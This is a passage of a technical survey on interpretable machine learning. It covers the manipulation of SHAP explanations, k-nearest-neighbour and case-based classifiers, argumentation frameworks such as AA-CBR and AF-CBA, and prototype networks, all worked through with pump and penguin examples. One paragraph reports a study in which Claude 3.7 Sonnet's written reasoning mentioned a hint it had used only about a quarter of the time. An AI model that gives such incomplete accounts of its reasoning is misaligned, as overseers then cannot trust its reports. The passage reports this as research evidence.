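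In the most worrying result, Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on a breast cancer dataset to 96 per cent accuracy, and trained it again on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart, so someone who saw only the explanations could hardly know whether the classifier had learned anything about cancer.

Bordt and colleagues advise auditors to ignore the explanations that a company provides. Checking whether an explanation matches the classifier requires access to query it, and an auditor with that access can test the classifier directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. The advice is sound for auditors, but most applicants cannot run such tests. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, though in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

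In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) still see no concrete way to tell which of two similar explanation methods is better. They also warn that altering an image too slightly for people to notice can produce a misleading explanation.

### Objections

A partial explanation can be true and useful, as one of Rudin's own examples shows. Zech and colleagues found that their neural network for chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the images, which identifies the type of machine and is unrelated to what the image shows of the lungs. Rudin writes that even an opaque model with explanations would have revealed this. The developers in this case wanted to find the fault. Bordt and colleagues also accept that post-hoc explanations are useful for debugging and scientific discovery, so their objection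 and much of Rudin's apply mainly where the parties' interests conflict.

Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that "interpretable" has no single meaning. It can describe a model a person could work through by hand, one whose parts each make sense, or one whose training algorithm people understand. Rudin accepts this and wants each field to set its own constraints. This works for research, but it makes her proposed rules harder to enforce, because someone has to decide which models count as interpretable before a regulator can ban an opaque model on the grounds that an interpretable one is equally accurate.

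Lipton also pointed out that a deep tree or a long rule list can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Rudin's answer is to penalise size during training, so that the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error enough to outweigh the penalty. She also notes that a large logical model can still give short explanations. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves reaches every decision in ten yes-or-no tests, so an applicant could easily check why she was refused. However, an auditor who wanted to know how the tree decides every case would have to read all 1,024 paths.

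Research on the internals of neural networks could eventually weaken Rudin's argument, because it examines the network's own computation instead of imitating its outputs. Researchers train a second network to separate the properties that superposition mixes together, then trace how those properties lead to an output. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that this method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried on one language model. The reasoning that language models write out is easier to read but isn't a safe substitute. In another 2025 Anthropic study, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Tracing the internals is more promising, but the second network only approximates the original, so Rudin's objection to imperfect copies still applies.

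## Classifying by retrieving similar past cases

Classifiers that retrieve past cases avoid the problem of imperfect copies, because the cases that explain a label also determined it. Case-based reasoning automates what an engineer might do when unsure about a noisy pump, which is to look up earlier times it behaved the same way and do what turned out to be right then.

Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described case-based reasoning in 1994 as a cycle of four steps, which Poché and colleagues summarise. The system retrieves the most similar past cases and reuses their solution for the new problem. Someone revises the solution if it does not fit, and the system retains whatever might help with later problems. The last step needs care because if a pump monitor stored its own labels as confirmed outcomes, one mistaken "run" would become a precedent for further mistakes.

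The selfBACK app for people with low back pain compares a patient with earlier patients who did well and adapts those patients' plans for the new one. *A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations* (Bayrak and Bach, 2023) describes the app's output as personalised exercises and educational content. Sandal and colleagues reported a randomised trial of the app in 2021, with 461 adults in Denmark and Norway. After three months, people who had the app as well as usual care scored 0.79 points lower on a 24-point disability scale than people with usual care alone. The investigators considered this difference small and of uncertain clinical importance. They tested the app as a whole, so the trial does not show how much retrieving past cases contributed.

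### Similarity and voting

The app has to put together a plan, whereas a classifier only has to choose a label, so it can often manage with the retrieve and reuse steps. The usual method is k-nearest neighbours. It stores each case as a list of feature values with a label, and compares a new input x with a stored case c by a distance such as

d(x, c) = √( w₁(x₁ − c₁)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − cₙ)² )

The weights w set how much each feature counts. If they all equal 1, this is ordinary straight-line distance. The classifier finds the k cases with the smallest distances and gives each label y a score:

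score(y) = sum of v(d(x, c)) over those of the k cases that have label y

The function v turns a neighbour's distance d into a voting weight, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. A plain vote sets v to 1 for every neighbour, while an inverse-distance vote sets it to 1/d, so closer cases count for more.

Suppose a pump monitor records temperature and vibration, both scaled from 0 to 1. It has six past cases in which engineers determined whether the pump should have kept running. The new reading is 0.5 for temperature and 0.4 for vibration.

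| Case | Temperature | Vibration | Right action | Distance from new reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | run | 0.424 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | run | 0.224 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | run | 0.224 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.8 | stop | 0.447 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.6 | stop | 0.361 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.4 | stop | 0.100 |

With k = 3, the neighbours are F, B and C. The plain vote gives "run" by 2 to 1. In the inverse-distance vote, F contributes 1/0.1 = 10.0 to "stop", while B and C contribute about 4.5 each to "run", so "stop" wins by 10.0 to 8.9.

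Other reasonable choices reverse the result again. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026) weights each neighbour by 1/(d + 1)², which greatly reduces the effect of differences between small distances. Under that rule, "run" wins by 1.34 to 0.83. "Run" also wins, by 11.9 to 10.0, if the monitor keeps the inverse-distance vote but gives vibration a quarter of temperature's weight.

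All four versions retrieve the same three cases, so an auditor who saw only the cases could not tell which label the monitor would give. The auditor also needs the feature weights, the value of k and the voting rule, and should ask why the developer chose them. The units matter too, because if the monitor measured temperature in degrees and kept vibration on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference of a few degrees would outweigh any difference in vibration.

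The rule for ties needs checking too. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) resolves ties over which cases are nearest in favour of the positive label. That is convenient for proofs, but an engineer would presumably want a tie to stop the pump, and might want more than a bare majority before letting it run. A vote also settles the disagreement between F and the two "run" cases by arithmetic, without giving any reason to prefer one precedent to another. Although the 53 per cent of the inverse-distance vote that went to "stop" looks like a probability, it need not match any observed frequency.

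Once the auditor has the rules, they can check the distance to a listed neighbour on paper in a minute. Checking that the developer has not left out a closer case is harder because it requires searching the whole case base.

### Which case to show

Under the plain vote, the monitor's label is "run", but the nearest case, F, which is the obvious one to show, is a "stop". Poché and colleagues warn that showing an example as support can confuse people if its label differs from the input's. They also point out that people may not see why the system treats two cases as similar. If both are red and round, a person may think the colour matters when the model relies on the shape. Listing how much each feature adds to the distance would help.

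A developer can instead deliberately show the nearest case with the other label. If the monitor's label is "stop", that case is B or C, which are equally close. Comparing either with the new reading helps the engineer see roughly what would have to change for the pump to keep running. The case really happened, so it cannot describe an impossible pump, but it may differ from the reading in more ways than necessary.

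The most persuasive case may be one with the same label that lies between the input and the decision boundary, where the label changes. Suppose a classifier judges that a driver is over the alcohol limit. A similar person who drank less and was still over the limit supports that judgment much more strongly than one who drank more. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, credit Nugent and colleagues with selecting cases this way and call them a fortiori cases. The argument depends on knowing whether increasing a feature makes the label more or less likely, as we do with alcohol.

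Distance alone will not find such a case. Poché and colleagues define a related kind of example, the semi-factual, as the training example farthest from the input among those with the same predicted label. For a pump labelled "stop", a program applying this definition literally would return D, which is on the wrong side of the new reading because it is hotter and vibrates more.

The pump monitor has no a fortiori case for either label. Every "stop" case was hotter than the new reading, and none vibrated less. Both neighbouring "run" cases were cooler and vibrated less. The reading falls between the two groups, and an engineer would probably learn more from knowing this than from seeing any single case.

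### Explaining the label by features

Explaining a classification by showing its nearest neighbours works when people can take in a whole case at once. Barceló and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical when each case has hundreds or thousands of features and nobody knows which of them matter. They study sufficient explanations and counterfactuals instead.

Suppose the pump monitor measures city-block distance, the sum of the differences in each feature, and uses only the nearest case, F, so it gives "stop". We can test whether temperature alone is sufficient by keeping it at 0.5 and copying the vibration from each "run" case in turn. Copying C's vibration gives (0.5, 0.2), whose nearest case is C, so the label changes and temperature is not sufficient. Keeping vibration at 0.4 and copying B's temperature gives (0.3, 0.4), whose nearest case is B, so vibration is not sufficient either.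 Barceló and colleagues prove that the test needs only these copied values, because no other values could give the copied "run" case a greater advantage over competing cases.

The only sufficient explanation here is therefore the complete reading, which doesn't help the engineer. A counterfactual is more useful. With straight-line distance, the closest reading that would get "run" is just past (0.44, 0.38), where B becomes nearer than F. A fall of just over 0.06 in temperature and 0.02 in vibration would therefore change the label. If the sensors' errors are that large, the engineer should not trust the label much.

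Whether a computer can find such explanations quickly depends on the distance measure. In the table, "fast" means that, for a fixed k, the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means no known algorithm guarantees this, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

| Distance measure | Closest counterfactual | Checking a sufficient set, k = 1 | Checking a sufficient set, k = 3 or more | Smallest sufficient set |
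|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | fast | fast | fast | hard |
| City-block | hard | fast | hard | hard |
| Number of yes-or-no features that differ | hard | fast | hard | hard |

Straight-line distance is easier to handle than city-block distance because the points equally far from two cases form a flat surface rather than a bent one. The inputs nearest to a given case therefore fill a region with flat sides, and standard optimisation methods can find the closest point in such a region. Where it is fast to check whether a set of features guarantees the classification, it is also fast to find an abductive explanation, though a smaller one made of different features may exist.

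A "fast" search can still be slow in practice if k is more than 1. With 500 "run" cases and 500 "stop" cases, a search for the closest "run" input must examine 500 regions when k = 1. When k = 3, two "run" cases can form the majority, so the search must consider every pair of them, both with each "stop" case that could be closer than they are and with no closer "stop" case. That makes more than 62 million combinations. Barceló and colleagues show that this kind of growth with k is probably unavoidable for counterfactuals.

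These are worst-case results, and the experiments were more encouraging. A laptop could compute explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases. In one example, changing 13 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 4 made the classifier label it a 9. But all the experiments used k = 1, so they don't measure running times for classifiers that take a vote among several cases.

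### Using cases to explain a neural network

A case base can also explain the decisions of a separate classifier. Keane and Kenny define a "twin system" as a neural network and a case-based system that run side by side on the same dataset. The network makes the predictions. The case-based system takes feature weights from the network, uses them to retrieve similar cases, and presents them as the explanation. For example, if the network predicts a house's price, the case-based system might show similar houses that sold for about that much.

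Researchers have obtained the weights in several ways. Starting in 1999, a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology set one feature at a time to zero and measured the average change in the network's predictions over the training data, which gives each feature the same weight for every input. Nugent and Cunningham varied the input to be explained, fitted a weighted sum to the network's predictions, and used its coefficients as weights for that input only. Poché and colleagues also describe a later method by Kenny and Keane, which computes a saliency map for every training example and retrieves the examples whose maps are most similar, so any fault in the saliency method affects which examples are retrieved.

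Explanations from twin systems are post-hoc because the network doesn't use the stored cases when it classifies. Removing F from the pump monitor's case base would change the inverse-distance vote from "stop" to "run", whereas removing a case from a twin system changes what the user sees but not the network's label. The displayed cases are at best evidence of what the network learned from similar examples.

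Retrieved cases can still help developers find faults. Keane and Kenny show a network that reads a handwritten 6 as a 0. Its case-based twin retrieves training images that are labelled "0" but look like sixes, which suggests that these examples caused the mistake. A developer could correct the labels, retrain the network and see whether the mistake disappears.

Cases that agree with a prediction are much weaker evidence that the prediction is right. Bayrak and Bach built a twin system with a separate case base for each class and feature weights taken from SHAP values. The system counts a prediction as "supported" if the most similar case has the same label. On a test with 1,950 wines, the network was right about 77 per cent of the time, making roughly 450 mistakes. The twin system supported all but 20 of the predictions, so more than 400 wrong labels must have come with a supporting case.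 Bayrak and Bach expect the share of supported predictions to be roughly in proportion to the network's accuracy. Even if the two rates were equal, the system could still support the wrong predictions.

Keane and Kenny looked through 1,102 search results and found only 21 distinct twin systems. Fewer than five of the papers they examined adequately tested whether cases made a model easier for users to interpret.

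### A test on hardware Trojans

Whitten and colleagues applied the idea to chip security. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture, and it typically stays inactive until a rare combination of inputs triggers it. Unlike software, it can't be patched afterwards. The researchers used 30 public benchmark circuits with 56,959 logic gates, of which 358 belonged to Trojans. They described each gate by five numbers, such as how many inputs feed the logic just before it and how many steps separate it from the chip's outputs.

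They trained on 60 per cent of the gates, used another 20 per cent to choose the alarm threshold, and tested on the remaining 11,392, which included 72 Trojan gates. The classifier, XGBoost, combines 100 decision trees. For each test gate, a separate program then retrieves the five most similar training gates.

The best part of the design is the record attached to each of these neighbours, which lists the name and version of its circuit, the line number in the design file and the name of the connection. An engineer can use this record to open the original file and judge whether the resemblance is meaningful. Many case-based systems would benefit from keeping such records, because an auditor can't investigate much with only a list of five numbers.

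The researchers measure how well the neighbours match the prediction by calculating "correspondence", the share of the neighbours' total voting weight that belongs to cases with the predicted label. The weights are computed with the 1/(d + 1)² rule. Correspondence averaged 96.51 per cent, and the researchers conclude that the case-based justifications are reliable.

That conclusion is too favourable, largely because Trojans are rare. About 99.4 per cent of the training gates are harmless. If the program had picked five training gates at random to explain a "harmless" label, correspondence would still have been about 99 per cent on average. Correspondence for Trojan gates is more informative, and it was only 75.28 per cent.

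Correspondence also compares the neighbours with the classifier's output rather than with the gates' true labels. XGBoost flagged 104 gates, of which 50 were Trojan gates and 54 were false alarms, and it missed 22 other Trojan gates, giving a precision of 48.08 per cent and a recall of 69.44 per cent. The paper's methods section describes the case-based method as inherently interpretable, but its results section shows that XGBoost classifies the gates and the neighbours are retrieved afterwards. The method is effectively a twin system with trees in place of the neural network, although the paper does not use that term.

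The random split also made the task easier, because gates from every circuit appeared in both the training and test data. When Whitten and colleagues held out a whole family of circuits at a time, recall fell to about 5 per cent and more than 97 per cent of the alarms were false. The five features evidently work poorly on unfamiliar designs, so precedents chosen by those features would be of doubtful value there. The study did not test the method with engineers, so it is also unknown whether the neighbours help anyone dismiss a false alarm.

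### Where retrieval breaks down

With many features, cases become hard to compare as well as hard to read. If 1,000 features take independent random values between 0 and 1, two cases are on average about 12.9 apart, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. Almost every case is then about equally far away, so being the "nearest" means very little. The effect is often milder in practice because real features are usually related to one another. Developers can also measure distance in a neural network's latent space, where fewer dimensions may matter. However, the choice of neighbours then depends on a computation that nobody can follow, so an auditor can check how the neighbours voted but not why they were judged similar.

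A wrong label in an old case can directly cause a wrong classification. Suppose an engineer stopped the pump in case F for routine maintenance, but someone recorded it as a necessary stop. With the label corrected, all three neighbours are labelled "run", so any voting rule gives "run". If k = 1, a single bad record determines the classification of every reading closest to it. A larger k dilutes such errors but also brings in less similar cases. Someone can find the faulty record in the case base, whereas in a neural network trained on the same mistake, the error becomes part of the weights.

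Privacy is a harder problem, because the explanation may consist of other people's records. A hospital that shows a patient the three most similar earlier patients could identify them even without giving their names, especially if they had a rare disease. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, an authority or court would decide how much of such records to disclose. People may also be entitled to have their records erased. Deleting a record from a case base is simple, but it can change the labels given to other cases, as removing F did.

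The case base also needs continual upkeep. When a pump wears or an engineer replaces a sensor, old readings no longer mean what they did. New cases add evidence but slow the search, since the simplest method compares each input with every stored case. Faster search methods exist, and Barceló and colleagues mention research on removing redundant cases, but deleting cases may also remove the grounds for earlier decisions. To audit a decision from last year, an auditor needs the case base, feature weights and voting rule as they were that day, so the operator has to keep dated copies of all three.

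## Settling conflicts between past cases by argumentation

Lawyers who face conflicting precedents have to say why one should prevail, whereas a vote among similar past cases only counts them. Researchers have long tried to program this kind of argument. An early attempt was HYPO, which Kevin Ashley wrote for his 1987 dissertation under Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It compared a new trade secret dispute with 30 earlier ones along 13 "dimensions". One was how widely the owner had disclosed the secret, since every disclosure weakens the claim that a particular person leaked it.

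HYPO cited a precedent for one side, responded for the other side with counterexamples and differences between the precedent and the current case, and then tried to rebut that response. This was useful for teaching law students, but a classifier also needs a rule that determines which side wins.

### Which arguments are accepted

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published such a rule in 1995. His argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A group of arguments defends an argument a if, for every argument that attacks a, some member of the group attacks that attacker. The accepted arguments, known together as the grounded extension, build up in rounds:

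G₀ = the arguments that nothing attacks

Gᵢ₊₁ = the arguments that Gᵢ defends

The process stops when a round adds nothing new. For example, if C attacks B and B attacks A, C is accepted first. C defends A, so A is accepted too and B is not.

*Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation* (Čyras, Satoh and Toni, 2016) describes AA-CBR, a classifier that treats past cases as arguments. Each case is a set of features with one of two outcomes, and an extra case with no features carries a default outcome. A past case attacks another with a different outcome if it has all of that case's features and at least one more. Only the closest exceptions count, so there is no attack if a third case with the attacker's outcome lies between the two. A new case attacks every past case that has a feature it lacks, because such cases are not relevant to it. The new case gets the default outcome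 if the default case is accepted, and the other outcome if not.

Suppose a pump should run by default. In case 1, a pump vibrated and had to stop. In case 2, a pump also vibrated, but it was on a test rig, where vibration is normal, so it was right to let the pump run. Case 1 attacks the default, and case 2 attacks case 1.

| New pump | Accepted arguments | Label |
|---|---|---|
| {vibration} | new pump, case 1 | stop |
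| {vibration, test rig} | new pump, case 2, default | run |

The explanation is a dispute between an imaginary proponent and an imaginary opponent of the default. For the pump on the test rig, the proponent begins with "run" and the opponent objects with case 1. The proponent answers with case 2, and the opponent has no reply. For the pump that only vibrates, the opponent can reply that this pump is not on a test rig. That reply also shows that being on a test rig would have changed the label.

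Without case 2, both pumps would get "stop". *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (2020) has a similar example, in which adding one case reverses a label by limiting where an earlier case applies. An engineer can therefore correct the classifier by recording an exception, without retraining.

### What the default and the attack rule can hide

Čyras and colleagues prove that if a new case has a single nearest past case, it gets that case's outcome whatever the default is. The nearest past case is the one with the largest set of features that the new case shares in full. The default matters when the nearest cases disagree. Suppose the only past cases are a pump whose one feature was vibration, labelled "stop", and a pump whose one feature was a new bearing, labelled "run". The pump to be classified has both features. If the default is "run", the vibration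 case defeats it and the pump stops. Changing the default to "stop" makes the pump run, because the new-bearing case then defeats the default. An engineer who wants the pump to stop in this conflict must therefore make "run" the default, but then any pump that matches no past case will also run.

Because only the closest exceptions count, a relevant case can have no effect on the outcome. This happens in the original pump example if we add case 3, {vibration, smoke} with outcome stop, and the new pump vibrates and smokes on a test rig. Case 3 does not attack the default, because case 1 lies between them, and it does not attack case 2, because it lacks the test rig. Case 2 still defeats case 1, so the outcome is to run the pump.

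*Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) addresses this by letting cases with the same outcome support each other. Case 3 then supports case 1 and, through it, attacks the default. Nothing defeats case 3, so the pump stops. Auditors of a plain AA-CBR system should look for ignored cases like case 3, because they do not appear in the dispute that serves as the explanation.

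Someone also has to turn each record into yes-or-no features. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) uses language models for this, which saves work but adds an opaque step before the readable argumentation.

### Learned weights in place of fixed attacks

Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, replace all-or-nothing acceptance with numbers. In their Gradual AA-CBR, every case has a base score, and every attack or support has a weight, negative for attacks and positive for supports. Each possible label has its own target argument, so there can be more than two labels and no single default. The strength of an argument a is

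strength(a) = max(0, base(a) + Σ w(b, a) · strength(b))

where the sum covers every argument b that attacks or supports a. The label whose target ends up strongest wins.

Here is the pump example again with invented weights. The targets "run" and "stop" both have a base score of 0.5, case 1 has 0.8 and case 2 has 0.9. Case 1 attacks "run" with weight −0.6 and supports "stop" with 0.5. Case 2 attacks case 1 with −0.7 and "stop" with −0.5. If the new pump only vibrates, its attack reduces case 2's strength to 0. Case 1 stays at 0.8, so "run" gets 0.5 − 0.48 = 0.02 and "stop" gets 0.5 + 0.40 = 0.90. If the pump is on a test rig, case 2 stays at 0.9 and reduces case 1 to 0.17. "Run" then gets about 0.40 and "stop" about 0.13.

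An algorithm learns the base scores and weights from the training data, as it would a neural network's weights. In the version that Gould and Toni tested, each case gets a weighted sum of its features, using learned weights, and a case with a higher sum counts as more exceptional. This allows numerical features but makes the method somewhat less clear than plain AA-CBR, in which case 2 was an exception to case 1 because it had the same feature and one more. With weighted sums, the only reason is that one sum is higher than the other, and the two cases may have little in common.

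The researchers tested it on four public datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | What the label is | Plain AA-CBR | Gradual AA-CBR | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | poisonous or edible | 48 | 98 | 99 |
| Glioma | grade of brain tumour | 67 | 86 | 85 |
| Breast cancer | malignant or benign | not run | 95 | 98 |
| Iris | one of three species | not run | 97 | 97 |

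These results are less impressive than they look. The neural network had no hidden layers, so it was little more than a weighted sum for each label, which many people would already call interpretable. The figures are also the best the researchers observed. Training often got stuck predicting the same label for every case, and succeeded from only 79 per cent of the starting points tried on Iris, 16 per cent on breast cancer and 11 per cent on glioma.

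Plain AA-CBR's poor result on mushrooms is probably due to how the data were encoded. Each feature is one value of one property, such as a particular colour, so every mushroom has the same number of features and none can have all of another's plus one more. The method therefore rules out every past case that is not identical to the new mushroom, and gives nearly all mushrooms the default label. Its accuracy of 48 per cent and average recall of 50 per cent are consistent with this. ANNA, an earlier hybrid that first cut the 117 features to 22, reached 84 per cent accuracy.

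Gradual AA-CBR did much worse in a later test. In *Deep Arguing*, Gould and Toni (2026) ran it on six tabular datasets, this time with a neural network to compare the cases. It ran out of time on five. On the sixth, glioma, it averaged an F1 score of 34 per cent (F1 combines precision and recall, and here weights each class equally). Their new method, Deep Arguing, uses a smaller case base and avoids pairs of cases that attack each other. It scored 82 per cent on glioma and came within about 1.5 points of an ordinary neural network on every dataset except chess, where it scored 76 per cent and the network scored 82.

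Deep Arguing also matched or beat ordinary networks on three sets of images. However, the network it beat on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, scored only 94 per cent, and well-trained networks have exceeded 99 per cent for years. In both methods the cases determine the label, unlike in a twin system. But in Deep Arguing a neural network determines how strongly one picture attacks another, and no one can follow how it does this.

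### Arguing about the objects in a picture

De Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, keep the features readable. A neural network finds the objects in an image and identifies properties such as shape, size and material, so that AA-CBR can work with features such as "large cube". The researchers used CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes whose classes follow known rules. For example, any scene with a large cube and a large cylinder belongs to the first class. In the training images of that class all the large cubes are grey, but in the test images they can be any colour, so a classifier that has learned to rely on grey will fail.

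On the three-class version, the method correctly classified 75.6 per cent of the validation images, which have the same grey cubes as the training images, and 75.1 per cent of the test images. The best competitor, a hybrid called NS-CL that does not use argumentation, fell from 98.9 to 82.4 per cent. Argumentation seemed to rely less on the misleading colour, but NS-CL was still more accurate. On a version with more classes, NS-CL scored 91 per cent and the argumentation method 63 per cent, even though the researchers had removed a class based on the relative position of objects because it would have required too many features for their method.

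The method also beat ResNet18, a standard image network, on the three-class test, scoring 75 per cent to ResNet18's 49 per cent. That comparison means little because ResNet18 was probably poorly trained. It scored only 59 per cent even on the validation images, where the shortcut still worked.

### A classifier for law enforcement

AF-CBA (a fortiori case-based argumentation) stays closer to HYPO. As in the drink-driving example, it relies on features with a known direction. For example, more casualties make an incident more likely to count as terrorism. Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma published it in 2022 to justify the predictions of an opaque classifier. When AF-CBA is used this way, the proponent may say that a difference does not matter without naming anything that makes up for it. This guarantees a justification for every prediction, correct or not.

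Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026), in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, removed that freedom and used AF-CBA to choose the label itself. In their example, officials must decide whether an incident with three casualties and simple weapons was terrorism. The proponent argues for terrorism by citing a past terrorist attack with 15 casualties and sophisticated weapons, which are more typical of organised crime. The opponent objects that three casualties make a weaker case, and the proponent replies that the simpler weapons compensate.

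One set of features can outweigh another only if it is more than three times as important. The program takes each feature's importance from the SHAP values of an opaque classifier, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves an opaque component in the process. An expert could set the preferences instead, which would suit a police force better because a defence lawyer could then challenge them.

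The program plays the game for both labels. If exactly one label can be justified, the program gives that label. Otherwise, it gives the more common label in the data. For most datasets, the table shows the better of the two versions. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Accuracy of always choosing the common label | Decision tree: accuracy (F1) | AF-CBA: accuracy (F1) | Decided without the fallback |
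|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate admissions | 92 | 89 (64) | 92 (72) | 86 |
| Telecom customers leaving | 73 | 73 (65) | 77 (67) | 71 |
| Terrorist incidents | 95 | 98 (90) | 95 (67) | 76 |
| COMPAS reoffending | 66 | 64 (59) | 67 (48) | 14 |

AF-CBA's accuracy is close to the tree's, but also to that of always choosing the most common label. F1 is more informative, and AF-CBA's F1 is clearly worse than the tree's on COMPAS and on terrorism, where the task was to recognise suicide attacks. AF-CBA could justify both labels for 86 per cent of the COMPAS cases, so the fallback decided them. No court should accept "most people in the data did not reoffend", or the reverse, as a reason for a decision about an individual.

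On the cases with exactly one justified label, AF-CBA had a higher F1 score than the tree and a random forest on every dataset except terrorism. This comparison favours AF-CBA, because its own arguments determined which cases were included. A fairer test would also let the other classifiers leave out their lowest-confidence cases.

Peters and colleagues suggest using AF-CBA to classify a case when it justifies only one label. Otherwise, a more accurate opaque classifier would choose the label, and AF-CBA would supply a justification afterwards. On data like COMPAS, the opaque classifier would then make most of the decisions. A safer design for police work would send the undecided cases to a person, together with the arguments for both labels. Peters and colleagues also mention defaults based on legal principles, such as the presumption of innocence.

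None of these experiments compares argumentation with a simple vote among the nearest cases, so they do not show whether argumentation is more accurate. One related result suggests that it may not be. Peters and colleagues describe a study by Nouwens and colleagues of more than 30,000 Dutch medical assessments of fitness to drive, in which traditional case-based reasoning was the most accurate method, ahead of models based purely on precedent.

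### Bad records, long disputes and misleading strengths

A single bad record can do more damage in AA-CBR than in a vote. Suppose someone wrongly records that a hot, vibrating pump was fit to run. That record attacks case 1, and AA-CBR will judge every hot, vibrating pump fit to run unless a more specific case prevents it. A hundred correct records of pumps that vibrated and had to stop would not help, because records with identical features and outcomes form one argument. But the dispute shows the bad record, so an engineer who doubts the label knows which record to check.

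Records that contradict each other are less dangerous here. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) presents a version of AA-CBR in which two cases with the same features and opposite outcomes attack each other. If someone added the case ({vibration}, run) to the pump example, neither it nor case 1 would be accepted for a pump that only vibrates. The default would still have an undefeated attacker, so the pump would stop. With images, bad records can come from the neural network misidentifying an object as well as from clerical errors.

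Disputes can also grow too large to read. In AF-CBA, they averaged fewer than three branches on three of the datasets but about 72 on COMPAS, and the largest had 1,093. Peters and colleagues point out that the COMPAS decision tree had 1,993 leaves. But checking one of the tree's decisions means following a single path, which averaged about 15 tests. The researchers also did not limit the trees' size, and much smaller trees might have performed as well.

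In Gradual AA-CBR, any two cases can be connected. The 96 training flowers in the Iris data form 4,560 pairs, so Gould and Toni leave connections weaker than 0.1 out of their diagram. But many weak connections can together outweigh a strong one, so a reader may be unable to work out the label from the diagram. Reducing the case base helps, but it can weaken the link to real records. De Olim Gaul and colleagues group similar images and use the average of each group as a case, so an auditor cannot look up the case in the archive. Their largest model still had more than 900 cases.

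Users may also mistake the strengths in Gradual AA-CBR for probabilities. Gould and Toni hope that users will adjust their trust in a prediction to its strength, but strengths, like shares of a vote, are not calibrated and need not match any observed frequency. In the pump example, the strengths on the test rig were 0.40 and 0.13, which do not add up to 1. If the arguments attack each other in a circle, the strengths may never settle, so Deep Arguing stops after a fixed number of steps.

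AF-CBA does not assign strengths to arguments, but whether it can justify one label or both is a rough sign of how far to trust it. In all four datasets, its accuracy was higher on cases where it could justify only one label, rising from 67 to 75 per cent on COMPAS and from 77 to 82 per cent on the telecom data.

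## Neural networks that compare an input with prototypes

Voting among the nearest cases works poorly on raw photographs. If a bird moves slightly to the left, almost every pixel value changes, so two pictures of the same bird can be far apart. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), Li, Liu and colleagues instead measured distances in a neural network's latent space, from the input to 15 stored vectors called prototypes. The network learns the prototypes along with its other weights and computes the label from the distances, whereas the network in a twin system does not use the displayed cases to compute the label. On handwritten digits, the prototype network was 99.22 per cent accurate, against 99.23 per cent for an ordinary network.

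Li and colleagues displayed each prototype using a decoder, which turns vectors back into pictures. *This Looks Like That* (2018) reports that the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when the training images were photographs. ProtoPNet, the network Chen, Li and colleagues present in that paper, has no decoder because each of its prototypes is the vector of a patch in a real training image. A patch can show one part of an object, such as a bird's head, so the explanation can compare parts instead of whole pictures.

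### From image to label

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet mainly on photographs of 200 bird species. An encoder, made of the convolutional layers of a standard image network, turns each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. Each vector corresponds roughly to one region of the photograph. The network has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all, and compares each of them with all 49 vectors in the grid:

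similarity = log( (d + 1) / (d + ε) )

Here d is the squared straight-line distance between the prototype and the grid vector, and ε is a small constant that keeps the similarity score finite when d is 0. If ε is 0.0001, the score is 9.2 at d = 0, 2.4 at d = 0.1 and 0.7 at d = 1, so only very close matches get high scores.

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. This score measures how strongly the part is present somewhere in the picture, but does not record where it is or how often it occurs. A linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 scores for each species, and the network predicts the species with the highest total.

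*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to work through by hand, with two species of penguin, five prototypes and a grid of four positions.

| Prototype | Similarity at the four positions | Highest | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
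| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 0, 3, 1, 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 0, 1, 2, 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The class scores are

emperor = 10·1 + 10·3 + 7·1 + 0·8 + 0·2 = 47

royal = 0·1 + 0·3 + 5·1 + 10·8 + 15·2 = 115

The label is therefore "royal penguin", and the beak in the bottom right of the picture supplies 80 of the 115 points. An auditor who has the similarities and weights can repeat this addition on paper, as with a point score, but cannot check whether the beak's similarity should be 8, because the opaque encoder computes it.

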